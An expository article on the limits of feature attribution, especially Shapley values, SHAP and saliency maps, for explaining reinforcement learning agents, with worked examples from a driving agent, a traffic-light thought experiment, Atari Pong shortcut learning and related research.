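# Limits of feature attribution for explaining reinforcement learning agents on complex tasks

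## Reinforcement learning agents and feature attribution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. Over many repetitions, often millions, it shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward. Reinforcement learning has produced agents that beat the best human players at several games and agents that control physical systems, including the plasma in experimental fusion reactors. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, and a person can't tell from its thousands or millions of weights why it made a particular choice. Feature attribution is a common attempt to provide something like an explanation by assigning each part of the agent's observation a number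 for its influence on the action.

### One agent, step by step

Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, trained an agent small enough to follow by hand. It drives a simulated car along a single-lane road and controls only how hard the car accelerates or brakes. At every time step it observes seven numbers, called features, which make up the state: the car's speed, its acceleration one step earlier, the current speed limit, the next two speed limits, and the distances to those two. The agent's action is a single number between −1 (the hardest braking) and 1 (the hardest acceleration).

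At 270 metres into a test run, the car is travelling at 21.7 metres per second and accelerating. The speed limit rose to 33.3 metres per second (about 120 km/h) some 20 metres earlier. The agent chooses an action of about 1, which is full acceleration. The simulator then moves the car forward by one time step, calculates its new speed, and returns a new state and a reward. The reward here consists of four penalties: for driving below the limit, using energy, jerk (an abrupt change in acceleration) and speeding. The penalty for driving below the limit is the gap between the speed and the limit, divided by the limit, which is about 0.35 at this point. One step later, the car is slightly faster, this penalty is slightly smaller, and the agent chooses another action. Around the 300-metre mark, a lower limit is coming up and the agent eases off.

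Full acceleration costs energy right away, and it pays only because the car is less slow on the steps that follow. So the quantity an agent should maximise is the return, the total reward from some point on, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Liessner and colleagues set it to 0.995, so a reward a hundred steps in the future counts for about 61 per cent as much as an immediate one.

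A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. This car's policy gives one action for each state, while many other agents compute a probability for every available action and sample from these. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its policy. The Q-function gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action in that state. The driving agent has one network for the policy (the actor) and another for the Q-function (the critic). During training, the critic learns to predict returns, and the actor shifts towards actions for which the critic predicts higher returns. After training, only the actor controls the car, and Liessner and colleagues set out to explain its output.

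### How explaining an agent differs from explaining a classifier

Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers, models that take an input such as a photograph and return a label. Unlike a classifier, a reinforcement learning agent cannot handle each input separately, and it trains without being given the right answer for each one.

A reinforcement learning agent makes decisions in sequence, so its earlier choices affect the features it observes later. In the driving example, one of the seven features, the previous acceleration, is roughly the agent's last action returned as an input. Liessner and colleagues found that this feature works like inertia, since it pushed the next action toward acceleration when the car was already accelerating. They traced the effect to the penalty for jerk, which discourages abrupt changes in acceleration.

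The data also depend on the policy, because an agent encounters only the states its own behaviour leads to, whereas a set of test photographs stays the same whichever classifier processes it. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) include this dependence in their definitions by weighting each state by how often the policy visits it when they average over states. Liessner and colleagues had a similar concern. They recorded new drives instead of feeding the actor random numbers, which might form combinations that never came up in training.

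Delayed rewards are another difficulty. No label marks full acceleration at 270 metres as correct, and its value shows only in the rewards that follow. Beechey and colleagues therefore separate an agent's behaviour (which action it takes) from the outcome (the return it collects) and from predictions of that outcome. In their example, a self-driving car follows road signs through a city. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, but a left turn would have led to the destination by a route of the same length. The sign explains the turn but contributes nothing to the distance travelled, so explaining why the car turned right requires a different attribution from explaining why the trip took so many miles. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work with Shapley values often left unclear which of these it was explaining, and that none of it explained outcomes.

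### Attribution as an explanation after the fact

Feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation, applied after training without changing the agent. The alternative is to build an agent whose policy people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules. For the car at 270 metres, Liessner and colleagues used SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide credit among the members of a team. The calculation starts from a base rate, the action the model would output without information about any of the features, then divides the difference between the base rate and the actual action among the seven features.

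| Feature | Its value at 270 m | Contribution to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (no features known) | – | 0.08 |
| Current speed limit | 33.3 m/s | +1.45 |
| Car's speed | 21.7 m/s | −0.78 |
| Previous acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | +0.09 |
| Four features on upcoming limits, together | – | about +0.16 |
| Total | – | about 1.0 |

On this account the car accelerates mainly because the limit is high, and its existing speed pulls the other way.

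The table is a local explanation because it covers one decision in one state. A global explanation describes a whole policy, and researchers usually build one by computing local attributions for many states and then plotting or averaging them. Liessner and colleagues drew each feature as a curve over roughly 800 metres of road, coloured red where the feature raised the action and blue where it lowered it. The current speed limit was strongly red in some places and strongly blue in others, so much of its influence would cancel out in an average of the signed attributions.

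Their plot also shows how easily a summary of one drive can be mistaken for a summary of the policy. The curve for the distance to the second upcoming limit stayed grey throughout, and they concluded that this feature seemed less important to the agent. But the car can sense limits only up to 150 metres ahead, and on this drive there were never two changes of limit within that range, so the feature stayed at its maximum of 150. A feature that never varies cannot receive credit, though this one might matter a good deal on a road where limits change every few dozen metres.

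A table works for seven named quantities but not for a video game, where the agent's input is an image and each pixel is a feature. Researchers instead draw the attributions over the image as a heat map, called a saliency map. To make theirs, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of an 80-by-80-pixel frame and compared the scores the network gave to the available actions before and after. The patch's saliency is half the squared distance between the two sets of scores. They repeated this at every fifth pixel across the frame. If the patch contains the ball, the blur makes the ball's position less certain, and a large change in the scores means that the policy was using that position.

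An older kind of saliency map uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a pixel's brightness changes very slightly. Gradients take little computation and have an exact meaning, but Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to read. They suspected that this was because following a gradient tends to lead towards images that no real game would display. The reason for blurring part of a picture, rather than covering it with a plain grey square, is that the square adds information as well as removing it. The square has a colour and edges, and might make a classifier more confident that the picture shows an elephant.

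SHAP values, blur maps and gradient maps look different but share a basic method. The researcher decides what it means for a feature to be missing or different, works out what the model would do in that case, and attributes the change to the feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) places all three in a single framework and sorts them by the choices each requires, such as the reference input that represents "no information" and the distribution from which altered inputs are drawn. Its main conclusion is that an attribution has meaning only relative to those choices, so researchers should report them. The methods still differ in what their scores can show. SHAP values are signed and add up to the model's output, while blur scores are squared and so cannot show whether a patch counted for or against an action.

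### From Atari games to traffic lights and power grids

Saliency maps were first applied to reinforcement learning agents playing games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console that had become a standard test bed. Gradient maps appeared in 2016, the blur method in 2017, and maps that mask whole objects in 2018. By 2019 some researchers were building attention modules into the network and displaying which parts of the input those modules weighted most. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed the papers that used such maps to interpret agents and collected 46 claims from 11 papers, all of them about Atari games.

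One of the best-known claims concerns Pong, a simple table-tennis game. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they first thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But as the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is fully predictable, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent. They may well be right, but Atrey and colleagues list this among the claims made without an experiment to test them.

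Greydanus and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether saliency maps can reveal that an agent succeeds for the wrong reasons. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame and trained new agents to copy an expert agent. For one group, the brightness of these pixels encoded the expert's move. Control agents got random values in the same pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed the difference in all three games.

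SHAP was applied to reinforcement learning agents a little later, mostly in engineering. Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, trained an agent on real traffic data to control the lights at a roundabout with 11 signal phases, then used SHAP to estimate how road detector readings affected the phase it selected. They reported meaningful explanations, though Liessner and colleagues note that overfitting and some unintuitive explanations remained problems. By mid-2020, *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation* (2020) stated that most attempts to interpret traffic-light controllers used SHAP, although it cited only two such attempts. Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, applied SHAP to another traffic-signal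 agent, and Liessner and colleagues applied it to the car in the same year. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, applied it to power grids. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Strategy Optimization* covers a central cooling system in the metal-processing industry.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of the 54 works that explain single actions by the importance of features, 32 use saliency maps and 13 use SHAP. Six works apply SHAP to whole policies, but four of these are also among the 13, so the survey covers 15 SHAP works in total. Of the 32 saliency works, 15 rely on attention mechanisms, most of which are built into the agent and so are not strictly post-hoc. Of the 238 papers squarely within the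 field, only 55 compared their method with another explanation method, and only 55 ran a user study.

Liessner and colleagues could check their results against ordinary knowledge of driving. A high speed limit is a reason to speed up, and a lower limit ahead is a reason to slow down. They also name the pattern that would have alarmed them, an agent that accelerates when it is already going very fast. Greydanus and colleagues knew where the hint pixels were because they had put them there. In ordinary Pong they had no such reference, only a saliency map that surprised them and an explanation that would account for it. For an agent that steers a fusion plasma or plays a game better than any person can, there may be nobody who knows how the task should be solved or which features ought to matter. It is unclear what a feature attribution can establish about an agent in that case.

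## What a Shapley value says about an agent's decision

When nobody can check an attribution against knowledge of the task, people can interpret it only by its definition. In the driving example, the speed limit's Shapley value of +1.45 is an average. Suppose someone reveals the features of a state to the agent one at a time and records how much the agent's output changes each time. The change from revealing a feature depends on which features came before it, so the feature's Shapley value averages that change over every possible order.

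Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament of 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and a vote passes with a majority. The three parties can join a coalition in six orders. Whichever party joins second gives the coalition a majority, and each party joins second in two of the six orders. So all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as the others.

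In symbols, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The characteristic function v gives the output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in output when feature i is added to S.

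Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. For an agent, v can be the probability of a given action. The axioms are then as follows, where F is the set of all features and ∅ is the empty set.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole change, Σφᵢ = v(F) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ. Two features that always cause the same step get the same share.
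- Nullity: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0. A feature that never changes anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: φᵢ(αu + βv) = αφᵢ(u) + βφᵢ(v). If an agent follows one policy 30 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent of the time, a feature's share is the same 30–70 mix of its shares under the two.

Nullity has to be a separate condition, although Beechey and colleagues treat it as a consequence of the other three conditions. Splitting the total equally among all the features would satisfy those three and still give credit to a feature that does nothing.

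The axioms determine only how to divide a total once v has been chosen. They don't determine the choice of v, which Sarpong and Commey describe as often the most consequential choice in this kind of attribution.

### Filling in the missing features

A policy network doesn't come with a characteristic function. The driving agent's network takes seven numbers, and it can't run on four.

One way round this would be to train a new agent for each subset of features. Beechey and colleagues reject it because training may never converge when the agent sees too little of the state, and because a new agent may not share the original's flaws. Another would be to replace each missing feature with a fixed value, such as zero. But to the network, a speed of zero means a stationary car, not an unknown speed. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022)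 shows how arbitrary zero can be with an example in which two equivalent models make the same prediction about the same man. Being male contributes 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code women as 0.

Most methods instead fill the gap with many possible values and average the outputs. The conditional choice draws only values that fit the known features:

v(S) = E[ π(a | state) | the known features ]

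where π(a | state) is the probability that the policy takes action a. If the known feature is a speed limit of 33.3 metres per second, the average covers only states with that limit. The marginal choice keeps the known features fixed and draws the others without regard to them, so it can combine a motorway speed limit with a car that is barely moving.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defined SHAP with the conditional choice and offered the marginal one as an approximation for cases where features are independent. The marginal choice is now the default in SHAP, according to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020). The two choices agree when features are independent, but an agent's features rarely are, because its actions make its speed, position and surroundings depend on one another.

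Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *Explaining by Removing* that the conditional choice is the only one consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. Beechey and colleagues add that it approximates the policy with the lowest mean squared error achievable from the known features alone. But it can credit a feature that the model never uses. If a model outputs its first input, and the second input is correlated with the first, the second still gets a share of the credit because it carries information about the first.

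Conditional Shapley values are also hard to compute. They depend on a distribution that is typically unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, so researchers have to estimate it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that the resulting values are highly sensitive to sparse data and sometimes counterintuitive.

Chen and colleagues describe the marginal choice as an intervention on the numbers that enter the model, rather than on the things in the world that those numbers represent. The marginal choice never credits an input the model doesn't use. Beechey and colleagues consider this advantage minor for neural networks, which tend to use every input at least slightly. Their main objection is that the marginal choice can give the policy combinations of inputs that correspond to no valid state, and they see no way to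 interpret what the policy does with them.

### Two agents at a traffic light

Suppose an agent observes the colour of a traffic light and whether a pedestrian is in the road, and then either goes or stops. Agent A goes only if the light is green and no pedestrian is in the road. Agent B goes whenever the light is green. During training, the light is green and the road is empty half the time, and the other half the light is red and a pedestrian is in the road. The two agents therefore behave identically, and perfectly, throughout training.

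Both agents go at a green light with nobody present. Under the conditional choice, knowing either that the light is green or that the road is clear is enough to know the other, so the probability of going is 1. With neither feature known, the probability is 0.5. The light therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first in the order and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the pedestrian feature, and both values are the same for A and B.

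Under the marginal choice, each missing feature is drawn separately, so a green light no longer implies a clear road. Half the draws put a pedestrian in front of the car, and only agent A stops for the pedestrian.

| | Conditional, A and B | Marginal, A | Marginal, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of going, both features known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the light known | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only the pedestrian feature known | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
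| Neither known | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Share of the light | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Share of the pedestrian feature | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 |

Even "marginal" Shapley values can be computed in more than one way. SHAP's default draws all the missing features together from one recorded state, so when neither feature is known, it uses only the two states that occurred in training. Agent A's starting probability is then 0.5, and its shares fall to 0.25 each. Agent B's shares stay at 0.5 and 0. One report could therefore give agent A's shares as 0.375 each and another as 0.25 each for the same state, and both could be correct.

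The agents differ only when the light is green and a pedestrian is in the road, which is the situation that matters most. Conditional values can't reveal this difference, however much training data there is, because they depend only on what a policy does in the states it visits. Someone who thinks a careful driver should attend to both the light and the road would be satisfied with agent B's values of 0.25 and 0.25.

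The marginal values do distinguish the agents, but only by querying them in states that never occurred in training. The outputs in those states are meaningful for agents defined by a rule, but a trained network's output at a green light with a pedestrian is an extrapolation that no reward ever corrected. It is still what the network would do there, and pedestrians do step out when the light is green. The objection to invalid states seems strongest for combinations that can't exist, such as a board position that no sequence of moves could produce, and much weaker for situations that haven't happened yet. The marginal average includes both kinds without distinguishing them. Someone who already suspects that the pedestrian feature matters could skip the averaging and test each agent with a pedestrian at a green light.

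### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

So far v has been the probability of an action. Beechey and colleagues' framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), defines one v for behaviour, one for outcomes and one for predictions.

For behaviour, v(S) is the average probability of the action over states that match the known features, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. When actions are continuous, like the car's acceleration, v(S) is the average action instead.

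For outcomes, v(S) is the expected return from the state if the agent has only the features in S whenever it is in that state, and all of its features everywhere else. In that state, it acts according to the behaviour version of v. Any change in return therefore comes from what the agent does differently in that one state.

For predictions, v(S) is the average estimated return, again over states that match the known features. Removing features leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged and only reduces the information available to the observer, or to the network that produces the estimate.

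Their road-sign example illustrates all three with numbers. At the first junction, either turn is equally good, and the sign points right and shows 10 miles. At a second junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the destination adds 10.

| | Behaviour (the turn taken) | Outcome (return) | Prediction (estimated return) |
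|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: direction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| First junction: distance | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: direction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Second junction: distance | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

For the outcome column, the return at the second junction is 9 if the car turns left and −1 if it turns right. If the car knows neither feature, it turns each way half the time, for an average return of 4. Either feature alone is enough to identify the junction and bring the return back to 9, so the two features split the gain of 5 and get 2.5 each. At the first junction, the return is 8 whatever the car knows, so both features get 0. The predictions start from 8.5, the average over the two junctions. The prediction at the first junction is 8, which is 0.5 lower, so each feature there gets −0.25.

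Direction and distance get equal shares throughout because, on this route, each can be inferred from the other. The light and the pedestrian got equal shares under the conditional choice for the same reason. The shares would be the same for a car that ignored the distances.

Shapley values for an agent's value estimate do not reliably show which features make the agent succeed. Several earlier applications of SHAP attributed value functions to features, including the work of Schreiber and colleagues on traffic signals. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives two examples in which such attributions mislead, in opposite directions. In the first, an agent on a small grid should always move north. The expected return is 8 from each of the two lower squares and 9 from each of the two upper ones. In a lower square, the vertical coordinate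 gets −0.5, because learning it lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8. But the agent goes north whether or not it knows the coordinate, so the coordinate contributes nothing to its performance.

The second counterexample is tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. An agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so the predicted return is zero in every position and every square's share of it is zero. In the example position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent will lose unless it blocks. The outcome attribution instead gives those two squares the largest shares, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

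Outcome attributions can also be negative for correct information. In another of their grids, the agent starts in one of two neighbouring squares on the bottom row. It should go east from the left square, and north from the right square and on the rest of the route. In the right square, an agent that observes neither coordinate goes north with probability 6/7, because north is usually correct, and its expected return is 6.83. If it observes only that it is on the bottom row, the left square becomes more likely given what it observes, so the probability of north falls to 2/3 and the return to 6.5. If it observes only its horizontal position, it goes north for certain and gets 7. Averaged over the two orders of adding the coordinates, the attribution is about +0.33 for the horizontal coordinate and about −0.17 for the vertical one. The vertical coordinate does not reduce the return when the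 agent also has the horizontal one, but someone who saw only the −0.17 might conclude that the agent would be better off without it.

If v uses the conditional choice, none of the three targets distinguishes agent A from agent B at the traffic light, because the averages then cover only visited states, where the two agents do the same thing.

Beechey and colleagues prove that if behaviour shares use the conditional choice and are averaged over states in proportion to how often the policy visits them, every feature's average is exactly zero. In the traffic light example, each feature contributes +0.25 to going at green with nobody present and −0.25 at red with a pedestrian. These contributions cancel because Shapley values measure departures from an average. The same holds for predictions, but not for outcomes. A ranking of features for the whole policy therefore has to drop the signs or weight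 the states differently, and readers need to know which method was used.

Beechey and colleagues warn that the shares are statistical and don't reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. In 2023 they analysed an agent that drives a taxi on a grid and has only four features. They reported that in one state the taxi's vertical coordinate mattered more than its horizontal one, because not knowing the vertical coordinate made the agent likelier to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place, which carries a large penalty. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates' contributions, and that their explanation had considered only some of the possible combinations of known features. Even on a toy problem, the people who devised the method had published a plausible explanation of the wrong numbers.

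### Estimating the values

The Shapley formula sums over every subset of features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The driving agent's seven features have 128 subsets. A Minesweeper board of 16 squares has 65,536, and Beechey and colleagues say that a board of that size, with roughly 175,000 states, is at the limit of what can feasibly be calculated exactly. With 36 features there are nearly 69 billion subsets, and calculating v for each one means averaging over states.

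KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, replaces the full sum with sampling and a regression. It relies on a mathematical equivalence. Take the simplest possible model of v, in which each known feature adds a fixed amount:

v(S) ≈ v(∅) + the sum of φᵢ over the features in S

If one fits this model to all the subsets by least squares, with the right weight on each subset, the best-fitting amounts are exactly the Shapley values. The weight for a subset of size |S| is

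w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With seven features, a subset of one or six has ten times the weight of a subset of three or four. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which in practice means that the fit must match v exactly at both, so the shares have to add up to the whole change.

The procedure therefore draws some subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. For each subset, it holds the known features at their actual values, fills in the rest from recorded states, runs the policy on the completed states and averages the policy's outputs. It then solves the regression using only the sampled subsets.

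Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, compared such estimates with the true values by repeating the procedure 250 times for one prediction from census data. Almost all of the error was random scatter, with almost no bias. Drawing each subset of features together with its complement (the features it leaves out) reduced the scatter considerably. They also showed how to estimate the remaining uncertainty, which the original method did not provide.

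More samples bring the estimate closer to the Shapley values of the characteristic function v that the researcher chose, but they can't show whether v was the right choice. The problem in the traffic-light example remains even though that example has only two features and needs no sampling.

Sampling is also impractical for an agent because it has to start again for every state, and again whenever further training changes the policy. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train neural networks to estimate the Shapley values, in a method called FastSVERL. To explain behaviour, a first network receives a state with some features blanked out and is trained to predict the probability that the policy would give to an action in the full state. Different states look the same once enough features are missing, so the best the network can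 do is output the average of their probabilities, which is the conditional value v(S). A second network takes a full state and outputs a share for every feature. It is trained with the same kind of regression that KernelSHAP solves. Explaining a new state then takes one pass through the second network. Explaining outcomes requires an additional network to estimate returns.

Beechey and Şimşek checked these networks against exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for behaviour, for outcomes and for the final Shapley values. An error of 0.01 would correspond to a typical miss of 0.1, which is large when shares in small examples are often around 0.25. Errors in the earlier networks also carried over into the later ones. They also tried dropping the first network and using a single randomly drawn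 matching state in place of each average. This halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact averages.

Beechey and Şimşek then moved to versions of Mastermind with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training still converged, after roughly a million updates for each network. But no exact values are available for comparison at that size, and the training loss can't replace them. The first network's loss would not reach zero even if the network were perfect, and a low loss for the second shows only that it agrees with the first. They acknowledge this and examine an example. In one position, the most influential features came from the three most recent guesses, which were enough to show that the code consists of one B and three Cs in some order. The empty rows and an earlier guess that had become redundant had little influence. The attribution matches how a person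 would reason about the game, which is encouraging, but this check requires a person who can follow the deduction, as people can in Mastermind.

### Attributing uncertainty

An action with a good expected return can still be risky. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) extends Shapley values to an agent's uncertainty about its return, measured by the return's variance. It splits this variance into two parts. Observational uncertainty comes from features the agent can't see and disappears once it sees them all. Inherent uncertainty remains even then, for instance because an opponent moves at random. *EXPOSURE* also attributes a third quantity, the agent's uncertainty about the values of the missing features, whether or not those values affect the return. A positive share means that seeing the feature makes the agent more certain.

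Farhadyar and colleagues' method, EXPOSURE, also changes how v is obtained. In FastSVERL, a separate network estimates what the agent would do with features missing, so an explanation may describe that network's behaviour as much as the agent's. EXPOSURE trains a single network on observations with randomly missing features, and uses it both to choose actions and to supply v for each subset of features. It is therefore not strictly post-hoc, since it can't explain an agent already trained in the ordinary way.

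EXPOSURE was tested on tic-tac-toe and a 16-square Minesweeper board, where the exact Shapley values could be computed. For expected return, the rank correlation between its attributions and the exact values was 0.67 against both a random and a strong tic-tac-toe opponent, and 0.80 in Minesweeper, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of the features. The better of two comparison methods scored 0.66 against the random opponent, 0.49 against the strong one and 0.68 in Minesweeper. For inherent uncertainty, EXPOSURE's correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.85, but for observational uncertainty against the strong tic-tac-toe opponent, its correlation was only 0.42. These were the best results among the methods compared, but the feature rankings were still some way from exact, even on tic-tac-toe's nine-square board.

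Farhadyar and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out the uncertainty that comes from limited experience, which is the kind that matters at the traffic light. Once an agent sees green, only one state from its training fits, so observational uncertainty is zero for both agent A and agent B. For larger tasks, Farhadyar and colleagues call for learned attributions like FastSVERL's and tests of faithfulness that don't need exact values for comparison.

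## Plausible, faithful and sound: three tests of an explanation

In the traffic light example, agent B's conditional Shapley values gave the pedestrian a share of 0.25, although B never stops for pedestrians. The values were correct by their definition, so identifying the problem requires asking separately whether the explanation is plausible, whether it is faithful, and whether the agent is sound.

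An explanation is plausible if it matches what a person expects. The fairest check is to have the person list their expected reasons, the features they think should matter, before they see the explanation. Someone who sees the explanation first can usually think of a story that fits it. For a careful driver, the expected reasons are the light and the pedestrian, so shares of 0.25 each are plausible.

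An explanation is faithful if changing the features it credits changes the agent's output, and changing the features it leaves out does not. Numerical measures of faithfulness turn this comparison into a score. The definition is incomplete unless it specifies the output and the interventions. Suppose the output is agent B's probability of going, and the intervention puts a pedestrian in the road at a green light. This is a state intervention, a deliberate change to the environment's state to see how the agent's behaviour changes. B still goes, so the attribution of 0.25 to the pedestrian is unfaithful. But if the only permitted intervention were to swap one training situation for the other, the light and the pedestrian would always change together, and the same attribution would count as faithful.

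Soundness describes the agent, which is sound if it relies on features that support success beyond its training situations. Here too, someone has to state which situations count. B would be sound in a town where nobody crosses on green. Elsewhere, B's only cue, the light, is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts success in training but fails when conditions change.

### When the three come apart

Agent B is the most dangerous case because its unfaithful explanation makes an unsound agent look sensible, so readers of the report would have no reason to investigate further.

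The opposite mistake is to reject a good agent because a faithful explanation of it looks wrong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained Pong agents without any information about the opponent's paddle, so an explanation that gives that paddle no influence must be faithful. Most people would expect a table-tennis player to watch the opponent, and someone reading this explanation might conclude that the agent was defective. Yet the agents scored about 17 on a scale from −21 to 21, compared with a human reference score of 14.6, by returning steep shots that the built-in opponent has trouble reaching. The strategy is sound for this opponent, though a faster one might defeat it.

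A faithful explanation is most useful when it exposes a shortcut, as Greydanus and colleagues' maps did with the hint pixels. However, those maps and the explanation for the Pong agent without opponent information both conflict with what a reader expects, and the reader can't tell from the attribution alone whether to distrust the agent or those expectations.

### Pong with the opponent's paddle hidden

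Delfosse and colleagues also trained ordinary Pong agents, convolutional networks that receive the last four frames in black and white. After 20 million frames, these agents scored an average of 16.4 over three training runs, compared with −20.7 for random play. Saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. A person would choose the same objects, since a good player has to meet the ball and send it past the opponent.

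The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, so the ball still bounced off it. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Agents trained with a different algorithm had similar drops. The agents trained without information about the opponent could play the altered game, so it was still winnable.

The shortcut exists because the game's designers programmed the opponent to follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded positions every tenth frame while a random player ran for 100,000 frames, and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore put its own paddle in roughly the right place by copying the opponent's. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue. The researchers discovered the shortcut through a different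 kind of agent, not through the importance maps. This agent was a decision tree that works with named quantities such as the distance between two objects, and it compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

The network could fail on a Pong screen with a missing paddle simply because it has never seen such an image. A second variation partly addresses this concern by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it once it has returned the ball, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is heading just when the agent needs to know. *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of 50 variations on 16 Atari games, reports that agents trained on ordinary Pong couldn't catch the ball in this version either.

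In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with agents that receive the game in different forms. Some get ordinary pixels, some get images with everything except the moving objects blanked out, and others get a list of each object's position and other properties. All of them trained on ordinary Pong and reached the maximum score there.

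| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops after its shot | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels | 21 | −4.38 | not reported |
| Objects as they look, background blanked out | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Objects as identical white boxes | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| Objects as boxes marked by type | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
| A separate image for each type of object | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |
| List of positions and other properties | 21 | −21 | −20.88 |

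Blüml and colleagues use these results to dispute a claim they attribute to the earlier Pong work, that an agent needs symbolic descriptions of objects to avoid the shortcut. Masked images were enough, and the agents that received object properties as numbers did worst. They interpret the scores as a sign that a convolutional network favours things that are close together in the image. On this interpretation, the network learns to use the ball once the distracting background is gone because the ball touches the agent's paddle. Masking protected the agents unevenly. With identical white boxes, the interval around the score of 11.25 ran from −2 to 20. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, changes to the cars' behaviour still caused large drops in score.

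The first row of the table also complicates the original finding. An agent that had learned only to copy the opponent should have lost almost every point when the opponent stopped moving. The pixel agents lost by about four points on average, so they must have relied on something else, presumably the ball itself, to return a fair number of balls. The description "follows the opponent instead of the ball" fits the agents given lists of positions much better than it fits the pixel agents.

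It is therefore less clear that the importance maps were unfaithful. Delfosse and colleagues say that their results call the faithfulness and granularity of such maps into question, but the maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, and the agents did depend on it. The highlight on the ball was unfaithful if an agent made no use of the ball, but the hidden-paddle test doesn't settle whether it did. The clearer error was in the interpretation. *HackAtari* describes observers being lured into thinking that the agents understood they had to get the ball past the opponent. An importance map shows which parts of the image the agent's output is sensitive to, but not what the agent uses them for. An agent that aims away from the opponent and one that copies the opponent could produce the same map. An explanation can therefore be plausible, and even faithful, while the agent is unsound.

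### CoinRun with the coin moved

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies, buzzsaws and chasms to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. The game generates a new layout for every level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route, but in the standard game the coin is always at the far right.

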